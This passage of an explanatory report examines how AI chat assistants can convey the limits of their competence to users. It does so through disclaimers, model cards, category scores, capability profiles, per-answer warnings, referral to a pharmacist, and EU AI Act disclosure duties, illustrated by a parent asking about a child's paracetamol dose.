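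Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's pattern of errors matches what the user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is of the pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but this doesn't bother users because its limits are clear. The diagram tool's errors also followed a simple rule, which a participant could have learned from ten examples. A chat assistant that mistranslates German tenancy terms doesn't show users such a simple pattern. Anthis and colleagues expect hard-to-notice error patterns to reduce reliance more than unfamiliar ones, but they haven't yet tested this.

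### Judging an answer by how it reads

Users also form beliefs about individual answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are old. Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

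The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the models' explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about the boundary that readers didn't get from the text.

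### Six messages for one parent

A provider can try to correct these beliefs in several ways, illustrated here with the parent who photographs a medicine label and asks in Portuguese how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old. The messages below are invented, and so are the success rates, which come from the earlier example.

| Form | What the parent might see | Definition of the boundary it presupposes |
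| --- | --- | --- |
| General disclaimer | This assistant can make mistakes. | None, since every answer carries it |
| Model card | Supports general health information, not medical decisions. | The declared range of use, usually with benchmark scores by task |
| Scores by category | Medicine 94%, children's doses 88%, photographed labels 81% | Tasks |
| Capability profile | Reading images 3.1, arithmetic 4.6, medical knowledge 4.3 | Capabilities |
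| Warning on this answer | The strength on this label is hard to read. | The chance of success on one request, or how unfamiliar the photograph is |
| Referral | Ask a pharmacist before giving any. | The same as the warning, plus a success threshold and someone who can do better |

The first four messages are the same for every user, while the last two depend on the request. The parent has to work out what the general messages imply for this bottle.

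### Disclaimers

*What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* (Lefkowitz, 2026) records the disclaimers that the main chat assistants used in September. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Gemini and Claude had similar lines about double-checking. Because such a line appears under every answer, it can't help a reader tell a good answer from a bad one. A parent who asks for a medicine dose and sees the line should think the dose just as likely to be right as before, unless they had thought the assistant infallible.

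"Important" may be the most useful word in the disclaimer's advice to check important information. Lefkowitz asks how a user is supposed to know which information is important. Users can usually judge this from the stakes, even though they usually don't know where the model's competence boundary is. A parent who asks a model to read a medicine label doesn't know how often it misreads labels, but does know that a wrong dose could hurt the child.

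The evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers made half the advice wrong. A reminder to verify the advice made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The reminder didn't significantly improve final answers on either task.

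In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tested. In one study they reviewed, medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard warning took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who didn't. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, so short experiments probably overstate its effect.

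Some users have a reason to ignore even a warning they believe. Lefkowitz points out that trusting the output without checking it is one of the quickest ways to save time. Gans models an employee who saves effort by delegating work to an AI while the employer bears the consequences of any errors. The employee will delegate some tasks that the employer would rather a person did, even if both know exactly how reliable the AI is. The employer would have to make checking easier or hold the employee responsible for the result, because better information about the boundary can't solve this problem.

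### Model cards and scores by category

A model card describes a model's intended uses, training, test results and known limits. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its tools and safeguards. Both can give far more detail than a disclaimer, but they often leave out what a user most needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier surveys which found that providers concentrate on the model's design, training data and intended use, and say less about its limitations and how they tested it. The paper also cites a gap between the performance that providers claim and what others get when they run the same models.

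A model card can also present the declared range of use as if it were the competence boundary. The provider may exclude medical decisions just to avoid liability, even if the model handles them well. And a parent asking the model about a child's fever has little reason to look for the card.

Publishing correct information elsewhere may not protect an organisation whose chatbot misleads a user. Blanchard and colleagues describe the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was on another part of its website.

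Gans recommends scores by category, which would give the parent actual success rates, but the rate depends on which category the parent looks up (the reference class problem). Under "medicine", the parent will find a reassuring 94%, although the rate for children's doses from photographed labels was only 70%.

The assistant could look up the score for the relevant category and show it next to the answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people, who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone. Others saw the suggestions of a simulated AI and believed it was 90% accurate overall. A third group also saw a note whenever an item belonged to one of two categories where the AI was right only 40% or 20% of the time.

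On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notes did significantly better than people working alone, but on the satellite images there was no difference. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as an improvement in all three tasks. The overall gain from adding notes to the AI's suggestions was also not statistically significant in any of the tasks.

In one bird category, two similar woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's suggestions without notes did worse than people with no AI at all, and the notes eliminated this disadvantage. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew they had to look for themselves. With the reviews, the notes made no significant difference in the categories they described. One such category was reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where the AI was right 20% of the time. Every review was either genuine or fake,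 so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict would have been right 80% of the time. Participants knew the AI's success rate but didn't use it to improve their answers.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be short, cover only the most common or serious failures, and tell people what to do. For the parent, "81% on photographed labels" is less useful than "check the strength printed on the bottle".

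### Profiles, and whether they confuse people

A capability profile would cover requests that fall into no tested category, but to use one, the parent would have to rate what the request demands. If the model scores 3.1 for reading images, the parent would have to decide whether a curved label with some glare is a 2 or a 4. ADeLe's researchers needed written scales and a language model to rate their questions. Each score in a profile like the one in the table also marks the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, so even a correct comparison wouldn't show whether the answer is safe to use.

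Morris and colleagues propose adding profiles of models' uneven skills to system cards, which they hope would help people compare models and decide how much to trust them. They accept that this information may confuse users, and they suggest addressing this with both public education and good interface design. They call research on the right balance urgent.

Some evidence supports the worry. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people more of a model's workings made them worse at noticing its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. But *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a user study of a one-page summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, in which some compliance experts found the card too simple and wanted fuller explanations. Both reactions make sense, because a company choosing a model for a new product can spend a week on its profile, while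 the parent has a minute.

Profiles can also mislead people who understand them. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, each participant saw a page that gave the model's name and scored it from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described a better model than the one they would use, and for another third, a worse one.

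People who had read the flattering page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before they used it, and those who had read the unflattering page rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, both groups' opinions had moved towards the truth, but the gap hadn't closed. The quality of their work depended on the real model and not on the description. The change in their opinions depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not on the quality of their work.

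Three scores on a web page can influence people's view of a model for at least a session, and experience corrects that view only slowly. This makes an accurate profile more valuable and an inflated one more harmful. Participants had to use the model they were given, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would have changed which tasks they gave it.

### Warnings on a single answer

A warning that appears only when an answer is doubtful avoids most of these problems, because the user doesn't have to match the request to a category or a profile. But the warning depends on a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, which models have for short factual questions but mostly lack for long tasks.

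Wording can pass such a signal on. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and looked only at the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers had more accurate confidence in the answers and were better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Most of these people knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of little help in finding a better one. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

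Other forms of warning have had similar problems. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the same admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. People given an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right, more than the AI's own 60%, but they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

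That success with explanations doesn't carry over to every setting. Blanchard and colleagues report that in other experiments explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. One possible reason is that readers can check each step of a logical argument, but an explanation of an unfamiliar fact may only make it sound more convincing. Sources help because they make claims easier to check.

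The parent has the bottle, so if the assistant wrote "I read the label as 120 mg in 5 ml", the parent could check that in a few seconds. This would catch a misread label but not a mistake in the dose for a child of that weight.

### Referral

The assistant could refer the parent to a pharmacist for that. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that is weak in the relevant skill could decline and recommend another model, or answer with a caveat. They don't test either idea with users.

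The value of referral depends on how well the model's signal separates wrong answers from right ones, and on whether the user still sees the answer. Suppose 1,000 parents ask about children's doses. The model would get 880 right and 120 wrong, and its signal would flag 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked out by the signal | 176 | 72 | 248 |
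| Answered normally | 704 | 48 | 752 |

If the assistant refers all 248 parents to a pharmacist and withholds its answer, the number of parents who receive a wrong dose falls from 120 to 48. If it shows the answer with a warning, and half the parents ignore the warning, 84 act on a wrong dose. But withholding the answer also means that 176 parents have to find a pharmacist, perhaps at night, even though the model's answer was right.

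Among the answers the assistant does give, the success rate rises from 88% to about 94%, still well below 99%. If the possible harm justifies a 99% threshold, this signal isn't good enough, and the assistant should refer every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. The referral helps only if the pharmacist is more reliable on these questions than the model.

Referring a user to another model is harder to justify. Different models often fail in different places, so a second one might well do better, but someone would have to test both on the same kind of request to know. A company also has a commercial reason not to send its customers to a rival.

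### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose limits between the companies that make general-purpose models and those that build products from them. Article 53 requires a model's provider to give the product builders documentation that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. They don't include a success rate on any task. A provider could therefore meet the minimum by describing the declared range of use in detail and leaving the competence boundary vague, although the general duty to explain limitations requires more. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk.

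Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act set rules on accuracy for high-risk systems, such as those for sorting job applicants. The instructions for such a system must state its intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used, and the known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. This information is much closer to a competence boundary. Providers can supply it because a high-risk system's intended purpose determines the kinds of request to test.

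The July 2026 amendment delayed some of these duties, and the Act now takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October.

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | August 2025, or August 2027 for models that were already on the market |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | August 2026 |
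| Accuracy and limits of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | December 2027 |
| Accuracy and limits of high-risk systems in certain regulated products | August 2028 |

The new deadline for Annex III is 16 months later than the original, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

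None of these duties would require anyone to tell the parent how often the assistant gets children's doses right. A general chat assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the Act requires little more than a notice that the parent is talking to an AI, unless that is already obvious. If a hospital used the same model in a system for sorting emergency patients, that system would be high-risk, and from December 2027 its provider would have to state its accuracy in the instructions. But the instructions would go to the hospital, and the parent would see them only if the hospital chose to share them.
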